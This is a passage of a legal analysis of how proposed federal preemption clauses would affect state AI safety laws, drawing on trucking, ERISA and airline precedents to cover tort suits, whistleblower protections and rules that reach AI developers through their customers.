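In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, decided on May 14, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett assumed, without deciding, that the clause would have preempted the claim if not for the exception. Everyone in the case agreed that common-law duties of care are part of a state's power over safety. The exception applied because a duty to choose a trucking company carefully concerns trucks.

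C.H. Robinson pointed out that, under this reading, brokers might be safer from lawsuits over trips within a single state than over interstate ones, because a separate section on in-state trips has no safety exception. Barrett admitted that she could not explain this oddity, but wrote, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was closer. He called "relating to" an elastic phrase whose breadth depends on context, and quoted Scalia's complaint in *Dillingham* that everything is related to everything else. He agreed with the result because Congress had deregulated the economics of trucking but not its safety. Federal law hardly regulates how brokers choose safe carriers, and he doubted that Congress would use such indirect language to let them operate in a "black hole". He took the brokers' objections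 about unpredictable verdicts and higher insurance costs seriously, but did not think they justified a different result.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer would quote Kavanaugh's opinion if the federal statute left AI safety unregulated. The opinion would be much less useful if Congress had given developers detailed federal safety duties. Barrett's opinion shows how much an exception can matter, but Congress could not simply copy that exception for state safety regulation into the narrow clause, because the clause deals only with safety and the exception would cancel it.

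The case also shows that a company can be liable for choosing a dangerous business partner. The White House's March 2026 framework asks Congress to limit this kind of liability for AI by stopping states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A developer whose customer used its model for fraud could then argue that only the customer was responsible, even if the developer had ignored clear warnings.

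### What "generally applicable" means

Blackburn's draft, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act all exempt generally applicable laws in some form. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) argues that experts agree on very little about the phrase beyond the basic idea that the law must not single out AI. SB 53 singles out AI, so it would fall outside the exemption. Bullock found some case law on the phrase in preemption disputes, but none that did much to clarify how courts would apply it to AI. Judges would probably take years to settle its meaning, and might disagree.

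Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* goes further and claims the exception has "no pedigree in preemption statutes". It suggests the drafters borrowed the phrase from constitutional law, where a neutral, generally applicable law can survive even if it burdens religious practice.

That claim is too strong. ERISA has exempted generally applicable criminal laws from preemption since 1974, and courts have had to interpret the exemption. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did so in one of the first decisions on it, *Commonwealth v. Federico* (1981). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York adopted that reading two years later in *Tr., Sht. Met. Wkrs. Wel. Fund v. Aberdeen BSM Wkrs* (1983). The exemption covers laws against conduct such as larceny and embezzlement, but not criminal laws aimed specifically at benefit plans.

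By 1987 this was the majority view, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Cairy v. Superior Court* (1987), a case about a California statute that punished employers for failing to make payments to benefit plans. Without an exemption, ERISA might have stopped a state from prosecuting someone who stole from a pension fund, whether the charge was ordinary theft or a special crime of stealing from pension funds. The argument for the majority view, as the court pointed out, is that the words "generally applicable" would mean nothing if the exemption saved both charges.

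Laws that cover all employers were harder cases. A Massachusetts criminal statute required employers to pay discharged workers their wages immediately, including any vacation pay. It did not single out benefit plans, but the Labor Secretary argued in a brief that the exemption did not cover it. A trial judge took the same view of part of Hawaii's wage law, according to Poole's opinion on appeal. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in the Massachusetts case in 1989, because it held that ordinary vacation pay was not an ERISA plan.

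The history of the phrase "generally applicable" settles the easiest cases. The phrase covers a law against theft or carelessness by anyone, but not a law that names AI as its target. Bullock is right about the cases in between, because the ERISA decisions leave unclear whether judges should look only at a law's text or also at why the legislature passed it.

### Testing the exception on three rules

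Suppose Congress added a sentence to each test clause: "This section does not apply to generally applicable laws."

A plain negligence rule would very probably qualify as generally applicable, because a suit against an AI developer would apply the same rule that covers surgeons and truck drivers. Similarly, a prosecutor can charge a pension trustee with embezzlement, even though the case is about a benefit plan, because embezzlement law covers everyone. The negligence rule would probably still qualify if repeated verdicts eventually created special standards for AI, as a developer could argue they would. Repeated verdicts against surgeons have created special standards for surgery, and negligence law is not regarded as singling out surgeons.

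A suit that the exception saves might still fail under state law. Just Security describes pending suits against chatbot developers over suicides and violence, in which the developers argue that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use one for therapy. If a court accepted the first argument, the state legislature could pass a law declaring that chatbots are products. But that law would single out AI, so the exception would not protect it. States could therefore be unable to fix gaps in their existing law.

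Judges are most likely to disagree about statutes that were written with AI in mind but never mention it. Bullock's example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. The legislature acted because AI had made copying musicians' voices easy and convincing, but the statute protects musicians from unauthorized copying of their voices by any technological means.

Judges would treat the ELVIS Act as generally applicable if they looked at its text, but might not if they looked at its purpose. *Cairy* gives some support to the purpose-based reading, since it describes the exempt laws as those "intended to apply to conduct generally". The text-based reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Supreme Court has recently preferred statutory wording to guesses about purpose, as Barrett did in *Montgomery*. The narrow clause would not affect the ELVIS Act, since copying a singer's voice is unrelated to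 catastrophic risk.

**A strict-liability rule for AI** would make the supplier of an AI system pay for harm the system caused, even if the supplier had not been careless. The broad clause would preempt this rule with or without the exception, because the rule applies only to AI. A plaintiff might do better by asking a court to apply the common-law rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, to the most dangerous uses of AI. That rule is general, so the claim would have a much better chance of qualifying for the exception.

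The narrow clause may not preempt strict liability. A strict-liability rule covering every AI system would pass the reference test, because it would still operate if no frontier developers existed. A jury would decide only whether the model had caused the harm, not whether the developer had tested enough, so the developer could manage the risk as it liked and pay damages if it failed. This is close to the kind of indirect economic pressure that *Travelers* allowed. However, damages for a catastrophe could bankrupt a company, and *Travelers* left room to preempt state laws whose costs are severe enough to force a particular choice.

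The meaning of "general" under the narrow clause is also unclear. A rule for all AI systems singles out AI but not frontier developers, the clause's subject. Courts applying ERISA asked whether a criminal law was aimed at benefit plans, so by analogy a court might find that the rule is general. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by limiting its exception to laws that do not target AI developers.

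### Verdicts

| Lawsuit | Narrow clause | Narrow clause with exception | Broad clause | Broad clause with exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or product liability, ordinary injury to one person | Survives | Survives | Contested | Probably survives |
| Negligence, catastrophe | Probably falls | Probably survives | Contested | Probably survives |
| Consumer fraud, exaggerated safety testing | Probably survives | Survives | Probably falls | Probably survives |
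| Breach of the developer's own contract | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Copying a voice, under a statute that never names AI | Survives | Survives | Contested | Probably survives |
| Strict liability for any AI system, catastrophe | Contested | Contested | Falls | Falls |

The precedents conflict on whether the broad clause would preempt an ordinary negligence suit, so that outcome is contested. *Morales* rejected an exception for generally applicable laws, which Congress had not written into the statute, and the CrowdStrike ruling applied that approach to a software failure. The airline injury cases and Kavanaugh's opinion favor the victim. Most of the "probably survives" verdicts in the last column would be "survives" if *Wolens* had not read a saving clause so narrowly.

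Even a clear exception might not protect every suit, because ordinary conflict preemption would still apply. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal auto safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. If a federal agency had reviewed a model's safeguards and allowed its release, the developer could argue that a jury verdict that those safeguards were unreasonable would undermine the agency's decision.

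## Whistleblower protections

Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger. They would matter more under either test clause, because both would end the incident reports that frontier developers must send to the states. But both clauses would also preempt California's SB 53 protections for AI workers. General whistleblower laws would be more likely to survive, although California's covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a training run can be dangerous without being illegal.

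### California's two layers

California's general whistleblower statute, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, covers every industry. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a statute or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employers may not adopt a policy that prevents such reports.

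LawAI identifies two gaps in this statute that matter for AI. The statute does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behavior. It also does not protect employees who report a danger that involves no violation of law, as is often the case with new AI risks.

SB 53 partly closes the second gap. It protects "covered employees" of frontier developers who warn that a catastrophic risk has put the public in "specific and substantial danger", even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They could be only a small safety team, or they could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to such an incident. The danger must also meet the act's threshold for a catastrophe, so an employee who expected a model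 to kill 49 people would apparently have no protection under this rule.

SB 53 also made the general statute more useful by creating legal duties to follow a safety framework and report incidents. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties is now reporting a violation of law. For example, a software engineer with no safety role could tell the Attorney General that the company had ignored its own framework. This benefit would end if the duties were removed.

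| | General statute | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All employees | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Suspected violations of any law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |
| Where they can report it | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
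| Contractors | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required at large frontier developers |

Large frontier developers must send monthly updates to an employee who uses the anonymous channel and give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employers must also give workers written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it.

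Covered employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim if the company identified and fired them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a larger threat, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

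### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors, and it protects a worker who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person.

In Illinois, SB 315 protects employees who report dangers from frontier models, and the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety since 2025. Connecticut's general statute is closer to California's, since it protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a public body. Any protection Connecticut wrote only for AI workers would face the same preemption problem as the protections in SB 53.

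### Ingersoll-Rand: no claim without a plan

Perry McClendon sold construction equipment for Ingersoll-Rand. The company fired him in 1981, after nine years and eight months, and said it was cutting staff. He believed it wanted to avoid contributing to his pension, which he thought would become permanent in another four months. (Under federal rules he had already qualified for it.) Texas generally let employers dismiss workers at will, but its highest court ruled 5–4 that a worker could sue if the employer's main reason for the firing was to avoid pension costs.

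The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Ingersoll-Rand Co. v. McClendon* (1990). Six justices, in an opinion by Justice O'Connor, held that the Texas claim related to a benefit plan. McClendon argued that his case was about the company's motive for firing him, not the terms of the plan. The Court thought this missed the point because a worker had to prove that a plan existed to win, and O'Connor wrote that "there simply is no cause of action if there is no plan".

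All nine justices also agreed on a narrower ground. They reasoned that ERISA already forbids employers to fire workers to keep them from earning a pension, and that under *Pilot Life* the lawsuits ERISA authorizes were the only remedy.

O'Connor distinguished the Texas claim from a generally applicable statute that works whether or not a benefit plan exists. Most state whistleblower laws are of that kind, so *Ingersoll-Rand* did not settle whether they are preempted.

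### Hashimoto: a general law and a federal violation

Jessica Hashimoto, who handled benefit payments at the Bank of Hawaii, complained several times between April 1989 and October 1990 that her superiors were violating ERISA. One had told her to calculate a former employee's pension from final pay instead of final average pay. The bank dismissed her, and she sued under Hawaii's Whistle Blowers' Protection Act, which covers reports about violations of any state or federal law.

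In *Hashimoto v. Bank of Hawaii* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii and California, held that ERISA preempted Hawaii's whistleblower act "to the extent an ERISA violation is involved". The court reasoned that a trial would probably require a judge to interpret ERISA, if only to decide whether Hashimoto had complained in good faith. ERISA itself also protects people who give information about violations, and the court read that protection to cover complaints to managers. It therefore treated her case as a federal claim and sent it to trial.

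In 1994, the Alaska Supreme Court wrote in *Andrews v. Operating Engineers-Employers* that courts had "uniformly held" that ERISA preempted state whistleblower claims of this sort.

*Hashimoto* is weaker authority now than it was in 1993, because it came before *Travelers*. The part of its reasoning that relies on ERISA's own remedy holds up better, given *Davila*.

### Botz: the flight attendant who refused to fly

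Courts have also disagreed about whether the airline act preempts state protections for airline workers who report safety problems. The answer depends on whether protecting a whistleblower affects an airline's services, one of the subjects on which the act preempts state law.

Anna Botz was a flight attendant at Omni Air International. In January 2000 she worked both legs of a round trip from Alaska to Japan, although she thought this would break a federal rule limiting a flight attendant's duty period to 20 hours. An official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later told her he thought it had. When Omni assigned her the same trip that July, she refused, and the company fired her for insubordination. She sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, which protects workers who report suspected violations and workers who refuse to commit them.

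The Eighth Circuit's *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002) held that the Airline Deregulation Act preempted both parts of a flight attendant's whistleblower case. Federal rules set a minimum number of flight attendants, so an airline that cannot replace one who refuses to fly may have to cancel the flight. The court concluded that a state law protecting such refusals had a forbidden connection with airline services.

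The court also relied on a federal program from 2000 that lets airline workers bring retaliation complaints to the Labor Department. Congress did not mention preemption when it created the program. The judges reasoned that Congress knew how broadly courts read the airline act and would have said so if it wanted state claims to continue.

### Branche and Gary: reports after the fact

Michael Branche was AirTran's only aircraft inspector at Tampa's airport. On June 30, 2001, a plane landed with an overheating engine. Branche recommended a detailed inspection, but the maintenance manager and two mechanics ran the engine at high power to test it. According to Branche, none of them was qualified to do this, and the engine overheated again on the next flight. He reported the company to the FAA two days later. AirTran then accused him of falsifying his time card by about two hours and fired him.

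In *Branche v. Airtran Airways, Inc.* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit let Branche, a safety inspector, sue under Florida's whistleblower statute. The court read "services" as the things airlines bargain over with passengers, such as ticketing, food and the flight itself. It reasoned that airlines do not compete on safety, so a law protecting a safety inspector's job would not interfere with the competition Congress wanted. Branche's report was likely to lead to an FAA investigation into the mechanics, but not to a canceled flight.

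The court accepted that grounding a plane affects services, and said Branche's case would have been closer to *Botz* if AirTran had fired him for refusing to let a plane take off. It also held that courts must decide preemption claim by claim rather than for a whole whistleblower statute.

Ray Gary, a co-pilot on a small private jet, had an easier case. He warned his supervisor that a newly hired pilot lacked the required experience and did not know basic procedures, and the company fired him a few hours later. In *Gary v. The Air Group, Inc.* (2005), the Third Circuit allowed his claim under New Jersey law. His report could not have disrupted service because no flights were scheduled, and the court compared the case to an ordinary employment dispute.

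The company also argued that New Jersey's law conflicted with the federal program. The court replied that the two laws gave workers parallel remedies for the same wrong, and that this was no reason to displace the state law.

### Watson: the Eighth Circuit changes its mind

John Watson was a flight paramedic for Air Methods, an air ambulance company. He reported one pilot for making cell-phone videos in flight and another for trying to take off with ice on the aircraft, among other violations. He said the company suspended and then fired him for making these reports. A trial judge dismissed his Missouri claim because of *Botz*, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed.

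The full court then took the case. In the Eighth Circuit's *Watson v. Air Methods Corporation* (2017), it held that the airline act did not expressly preempt claims over reports made after the event. It applied no presumption against preemption, so its reasons rest on the clause itself:

- A worker who wins gets a remedy for the firing, and the airline does not have to change its safety practices.
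- A report usually leads to an investigation, which has little direct effect on flights.
- The claim resembles ordinary employment laws, such as those on wages and discrimination, which courts generally allow against airlines.
- Laws about safety are not the same as laws about services. Three other appeals courts, covering 15 states, had allowed such claims for years, and Air Methods had no evidence that this had affected service.
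- The federal whistleblower program did not widen the preemption clause.

*Watson* overruled only part of *Botz*, so a flight attendant who refuses to fly may still lose in the Eighth Circuit. The court also declined to consider whether federal law preempted Watson's claim by implication, because the company had raised that argument too late.

### An engineer reports a dangerous training run

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer tests models for dangerous abilities. During a training run, she concludes that the new model could help someone make a pathogen and that the company's safeguards are too weak. No law forbids the run, and the company is following its published framework. She writes to the state Attorney General, and the company fires her.

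Without a federal preemption clause, she would have a good claim in California under SB 53, because testing for dangerous abilities should make her a covered employee. She would have no claim under California's general whistleblower statute, since she did not report a violation of law. In New York, she could use the state's general whistleblower statute.

#### In California

Either test clause would defeat her SB 53 claim, because she would have to prove that her employer was a frontier developer and that the danger came from a catastrophic risk, just as McClendon had to prove that a pension plan existed. California could argue that SB 53 regulates firing rather than risk management, but McClendon made nearly the same argument and lost. The airline cases would not help California, because the state laws in those cases covered every employer and did not mention airlines.

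The anonymous channel requirement would also be preempted. It applies only to large frontier developers and governs how warnings about catastrophic risk reach their directors, which is a central part of managing that risk.

#### In New York

New York's general whistleblower law passes the reference test because it would work the same way if there were no frontier developers. The connection test is harder, and its result depends on the clause.

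Under the narrow clause, the developer would rely on *Hashimoto*. To decide whether the engineer reasonably believed the training run was dangerous, a court would have to examine how the company managed catastrophic risk. The developer would add that Branche won partly because safety was outside the airline act's purpose, whereas the narrow clause is about safety.

New York would cite *Watson* in response. A verdict for the engineer would give her money or her job back, but the developer could continue the run. New York could also point out that Hashimoto still had a federal claim, whereas the engineer might have none. The outcome is contested, but the developer would be more likely to win if the federal statute had its own whistleblower remedy.

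The broad clause would probably not preempt New York's law. The airline cases would matter more there, and four appeals courts now allow whistleblower claims over reports made after the event. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has not ruled on airline whistleblowers, but in 1997 it let an age discrimination claim against Delta go ahead because the claim would not affect competition.

The engineer's case would be weaker if she had refused to start the run instead of reporting it. New York's law also protects workers who refuse to take part in a dangerous practice, but the developer would compare her to Botz. The comparison is imperfect because an airline may not legally fly without enough flight attendants, while a developer can usually ask someone else to start the run. Still, protecting refusals gives safety staff some power to delay a run, which comes closer than protecting reports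 does to regulating how the company manages risk.

| State claim | Narrow test clause | Broad test clause |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: employee reports a catastrophic danger | Falls | Falls |
| SB 53: anonymous channel and reports to directors | Falls | Falls |
| General law: employee reports ordinary lawbreaking, such as accounting fraud | Survives | Survives |
| General law: employee reports a breach of the state's frontier AI act | Probably falls | Probably falls |
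| General law: employee reports a breach of a federal AI safety duty | Contested | Probably survives |
| General law like New York's: employee reports a lawful but dangerous training run | Contested | Probably survives |
| The same law: employee refuses to work on the run | Probably falls | Contested |

An exception for generally applicable laws would very probably save New York's law and would not save SB 53's protections.

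### The gap that would remain

California's general statute would survive, but it would protect fewer AI workers than it does now. If a clause preempted the framework and reporting duties, an employee who reported a breach of them would no longer be reporting a violation of valid state law. An employee who reported before any court had ruled might still win by showing reasonable cause to believe that the state law applied, but later whistleblowers would find that difficult. Reports of federal violations would still be protected, so workers' protection would depend heavily on whether Congress had created federal safety duties.

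Under either clause, a California employee who reported a danger that broke no law would have no clear protection. Federal whistleblower laws for private-sector employees mostly cover specific industries or subjects.

California could reduce the gap by amending its general statute to cover any substantial danger to public health or safety, as New York's does. The amended statute would apply to hospitals and chemical plants as well as AI companies. It would be contested under the narrow clause but would have a much better chance of surviving than SB 53's protections.

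### Two federal proposals

Congress could also protect AI workers itself. Section 113 of the June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The sponsors left that section out of the FRONTIER Act.

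The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, including Blackburn, whose later draft includes a "related to" clause.

| | Obernolte-Trahan draft | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
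| What they can report | Violations of federal AI law | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| What they can recover | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs |
| Effect on state law | Preempts laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Does not mention state law |

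The summary of the draft suggests that the engineer would have had no claim, because the training run broke no federal law. But under the Senate bill, she could argue that the company had failed to respond properly to a substantial danger. The bill would also protect a security engineer who warned that a thief could copy a model's weights, even before any theft or injury occurred.

Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate" leading state whistleblower protections to nationwide standards, which is only partly right. The draft covered contractors, which SB 53 does not, and it was not limited to safety staff. But SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law, and the summary of the draft mentions only violations.

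The Senate bill would also let workers enforce these rights by first complaining to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or to force the worker into arbitration first.

If Congress combined the Senate bill with a "relates to" clause, the engineer would have a federal claim in every state. A developer would then cite *Hashimoto* to argue that this claim replaced New York's. New York would have a good answer based on the airline cases, because the Senate bill adopts the complaint procedure and burdens of proof of the federal airline whistleblower program, and four appeals courts have refused to treat that program as a reason to preempt state claims. Nothing in the Senate bill makes its remedies exclusive, unlike those under ERISA.

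## Laws that reach developers through their customers

Frontier developers sell access to their models to hospitals, power companies, app makers and state governments. A state that could no longer regulate the developers might regulate these customers instead. It could require hospitals and power companies to use only models that an independent auditor has checked, or hold chatbot apps to a standard that their makers can meet only if the developer retrains the model. It could also put safety conditions in its own purchasing contracts.

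These rules would impose no duties on developers, but to win the business, a developer might have to change how it trains or tests its models. In the closest ERISA cases, which are about prescription drugs, states tried to influence health plans by regulating the companies the plans hire.

### Rutledge: a higher price

Most health plans hire a pharmacy benefit manager to run their drug coverage. When a member fills a prescription, the manager pays the pharmacy and then bills the plan, often for more than it paid. Arkansas legislators worried that managers were paying pharmacies less than the drugs cost, and that rural and independent pharmacies would close. Act 900, passed in 2015, required managers to pay Arkansas pharmacies at least what the pharmacies had paid their wholesalers. It also let pharmacies appeal low payments and refuse to fill prescriptions that would lose them money.

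The trade association for the 11 largest managers sued, and the lower courts held that ERISA preempted the act. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), all eight participating Supreme Court justices sided with Arkansas. Justice Sotomayor wrote that Act 900 passed the reference test because it covered managers whether or not they worked for ERISA plans, and the connection test because it regulated only costs. Plans might pay more for drugs in Arkansas than in Arizona, but they could offer the same benefits in both. She thought the act was less intrusive than the hospital surcharges in *Travelers*, which had favored one group of insurers.

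The association also objected to the appeals because, if a pharmacy won, a plan might have to recalculate what it and the patient owed, under Arkansas's rules and deadlines. Sotomayor replied that any contract dispute over the price of a medical benefit could have the same result. She accepted that higher costs might lead plans to cut benefits or charge their members more, but held that this was not enough for preemption.

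### Oklahoma and Tennessee: a different plan

Pharmacy benefit managers save money for health plans by sending patients to a limited network of pharmacies. Some pharmacies accept lower payments in return for "preferred" status, which brings them more customers because patients pay less there. Managers often own pharmacies and give them this status.

In 2019 Oklahoma passed a law to protect independent pharmacies from these practices. The Tenth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Mulready* (2023) dealt with four of its provisions:

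- In cities, at least 90 percent of the people a manager covered had to live within two miles of a pharmacy in its network. The distances were longer in suburbs and rural areas, and mail-order pharmacies did not count.
- Any pharmacy that accepted the manager's terms could join the preferred network.
- Managers could not use discounts to steer patients toward particular pharmacies.
- Managers could not reject a pharmacy because one of its pharmacists was on probation with the state pharmacy board.

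Oklahoma argued that it was regulating managers rather than benefit plans, and that no plan had to hire a manager. Judge Phillips rejected this. Managers ran drug benefits for about 270 million Americans, and a plan without one would lose its bargaining power. He quoted an earlier ruling that the decision to use a manager was "in reality no choice at all", and concluded that regulating managers amounted to regulating plans.

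Phillips then held that ERISA preempted all four provisions for ERISA plans. The choice of pharmacies and the price a patient pays at each one are part of the benefit that a plan offers. Under Oklahoma's law, a plan could no longer offer a small preferred network or lower prices by mail. The trial judge had upheld the provisions because they did not force plans to make any specific choice. Phillips answered that on this view a state could regulate plans without limit as long as it left them two options.

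The probation rule was the closest question. The federal government argued that the rule should survive because it had only a minor effect on a plan's design, and the Eighth Circuit had upheld a similar North Dakota rule in 2021. Phillips declined to follow the Eighth Circuit because he found its reasoning too thin. He thought a plan could reasonably want to keep disciplined pharmacists out of its network.

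Tennessee legislators took *Rutledge* as permission to regulate pharmacy benefit managers more strictly, and passed laws in 2021 and 2022. The state's insurance commissioner read the first law as covering ERISA plans, and the second covered them expressly. McKee Foods funds its own health plan and has nearly 7,000 employees, more than half of them outside Tennessee. It had removed a pharmacy from the plan's network after an audit found problems with its billing, and later opened its own pharmacy, where its workers paid less. Tennessee's laws gave any licensed pharmacy the right to join a network if it accepted the network's terms, and they prohibited the discount at McKee's pharmacy.

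In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit held that ERISA preempted both rules. Tennessee pointed out that it had not named any pharmacy that a plan must include. Judge Davis replied that the plan had still lost control over the size of its network. She agreed with the trial judge that banning different copayments is the same as requiring identical ones. Slightly different rules in other states would also force a national employer to redesign its plan for each state.

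Rachel Alexander, a lawyer for health plans, said in Bloomberg Government's *State Pharmacy Laws Under Microscope After Appeals Court Rulings* that two circuits were now "headed in the same direction". Her firm, Mintz, warned in *Sixth Circuit Holds ERISA Preempts Tennessee's Pharmacy Anti-Steering Laws* (2026) that the ruling casts doubt on similar laws in many other states. The Eighth Circuit's North Dakota decision shows that not every circuit is headed that way.

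### Raising a cost and dictating a choice

An employer with workers in many states could keep its usual drug plan in Arkansas by paying more, but in Oklahoma or Tennessee it could not keep a small preferred network at any price. The most useful way to separate the cases is by whether the employer can pay to keep its plan. A state law that leaves that option raises a cost, while one that removes it dictates a choice. The distinction disappears when the cost is so high that nobody would pay it.

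Suppose a state put a 2 percent tax on the AI software that hospitals buy. Developers might sell a little less, but they could manage catastrophic risk exactly as before, so the narrow clause would not preempt the tax. If the state instead prohibited hospitals from using any model without a safety audit, a developer could not keep supplying hospitals by paying money instead of getting an audit.

Even then, the developer could give up the state's hospitals and keep all its other customers, whereas a health plan could hardly operate without a manager. This difference gives the state a respectable argument under the ERISA cases, but the argument weakens as the rule covers more customers. If no business in the state could use an unaudited model, the developer would have to submit to the audit or lose all its business customers there.

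### Rowe: telling customers what to buy

The state's argument is weaker under the trucking statute. In 2003 Maine tried to stop minors from buying cigarettes online. It required tobacco sellers to use a delivery service that checked the buyer's age and signature and asked anyone under 27 for photo identification. A second provision treated a delivery company as knowing that a package contained tobacco if the label showed this or the sender was on a state list of unlicensed sellers. Trucking associations sued, relying on the trucking statute's "related to" clause.

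In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008), the Supreme Court unanimously held that both provisions were preempted. The second was the easier case because it made carriers check every package. Justice Breyer conceded that the first was less direct because it "tells shippers what to choose rather than carriers what to do", but he reasoned that carriers would still have to offer a service that the market had not produced. He quoted a 2004 decision on which vehicles fleet operators in the Los Angeles area could buy, in which the Court had said that treating restrictions on buyers differently from restrictions on sellers "would make no sense".

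Maine argued that because it could have banned tobacco shipments, it must be free to impose a milder rule. Breyer answered that this reasoning would also let a state control carriers' routes and prices, as long as it stopped short of a ban. He did not ask whether carriers could have refused to deliver tobacco.

Maine also asked for a public health exception. Breyer found none in the statute and thought Congress was unlikely to have implied one, because so many products carry some health risk. He left room for general laws that affect truck drivers only as members of the public, such as a ban on smoking in certain places. Justice Ginsburg joined the opinion but wrote that Congress had perhaps overlooked the "large regulatory gap" it left, and urged Congress to fill it.

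*Rowe* is a deregulation case, so it fits the broad clause best. But its point about buyers and sellers does not depend on deregulation. The 2004 decision that Breyer quoted was about the Clean Air Act, which imposes heavy federal duties on carmakers, so a developer could also cite *Rowe* under the narrow clause.

### Audited models in hospitals and utilities

The broad clause would preempt any state rule barring hospitals or utilities from using unaudited AI models, because the rule applies only to AI. A state could not avoid this by saying that it was regulating medicine or electricity, as states have long done, because under *Mackey* a law that singles out the clause's subject is preempted even if its purpose is good.

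Whether a rule survives the narrow clause depends on what the auditor checks. If a hospital needs proof that a model reads X-rays accurately and does not invent drug doses, the rule would probably survive. That audit has almost nothing to do with weapons or loss of control, and it would apply equally to small medical models far below the frontier threshold.

An audit rule for utilities is a harder case. The state would worry mainly that a model could shut down the power grid, which could count as a catastrophe under the statute. If the auditor examined how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and protects its model weights, the rule would do through utilities what Illinois's audit law does directly. *Rowe* suggests that the narrow clause would probably preempt it. The state's best reply, that a developer can do without one state's utilities as customers, makes this conclusion less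 certain.

The state could reduce the risk of preemption by instead prohibiting utilities from letting any AI system control the grid without a human operator's approval. This rule would probably survive the narrow clause because it would govern how utilities run their equipment, not developers' safety practices. The broad clause would still preempt it. Under the narrow clause, a state might therefore be able to restrict AI severely but not require safer AI. This result is odd, but *Rowe* produced much the same one for tobacco deliveries.

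The state could also require independent testing of all the equipment and software that hospitals use for treatment, from infusion pumps to AI models. This law would survive the narrow clause. It would probably survive the broad one too, because it treats AI like any other medical tool, and in *Travelers* the Court was unwilling to read "relate to" as canceling ordinary rules on the quality of hospital care.

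### Chatbots that only retraining can fix

Many companies run chatbots on a model that another company developed. These operators can give the model instructions and filter out some of its answers, but they usually cannot retrain it. Developers run some of the biggest chatbots themselves.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. Operators can meet such a duty with instructions and filters. A stricter law might make them liable whenever a chatbot encouraged self-harm, however cleverly the user worded the request. If filters kept failing, operators would have to ask the developer for a retrained model or stop offering the chatbot.

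The narrow clause would not preempt the stricter law, mainly because of the law's subject. Encouraging one person to harm himself is a serious danger but not a catastrophic risk. The developer would need to retrain the model, but it could do so without changing how it manages the risk of pandemics or large cyberattacks.

Suppose the state prohibits operators from offering any chatbot that can be tricked into helping a user make a pathogen. This law would still apply to operators and models of every size, so it would pass the reference test. But it would set a standard for one of the main dangers that frontier developers test for, and only the developer could meet it. The narrow clause would probably preempt the law, for the same reason that Maine could not set delivery standards through tobacco sellers. If an operator could comply by adding its own filter, the state would have a much better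 case, since the developer would not have to change anything.

The broad clause would preempt both laws and SB 243, because all three apply only to AI systems. A developer would not need to prove that it had to retrain anything.

### The state as buyer and as regulator

States also buy software, and a buyer may normally choose what it wants. Two labor cases show when courts accept that a state is acting as a buyer.

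Wisconsin refused to buy from any company that had broken the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and employers, in three separate cases within five years. Each ban lasted three years. In 1982 the state banned Gould Inc. for violations at divisions that were all outside Wisconsin and that Gould no longer owned. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), Justice Blackmun wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the ban was "tantamount to regulation". Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter violations of labor law. Congress had given that job to a federal agency, and it made little difference that Wisconsin was withholding money instead of imposing a fine.

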